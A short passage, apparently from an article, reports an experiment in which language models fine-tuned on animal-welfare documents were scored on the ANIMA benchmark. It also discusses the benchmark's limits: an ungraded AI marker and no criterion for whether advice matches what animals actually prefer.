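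The second copy's score rose by about 11 points over the same period, although none of its extra training was about animals, so ANIMA must partly measure how well a model answers questions. Comparing two models trained in the same way on different documents avoids some of this problem. The model trained on documents about animal welfare scored 55.7 per cent, and the one trained on documents about building denser cities scored 44.8. The animal welfare documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, although they never mentioned people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked how closely the AI marker agrees with human experts.

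The method trains a general attitude but doesn't supply measurements of what animals choose or work for. A language model may be able to report many of those findings from its original training when asked. But none of ANIMA's 13 criteria covers whether a recommendation fits what the animals prefer. A model could score well by kindly advising a farmer to give caged hens a little more bare floor, even though the hens would rather have somewhere to scratch.
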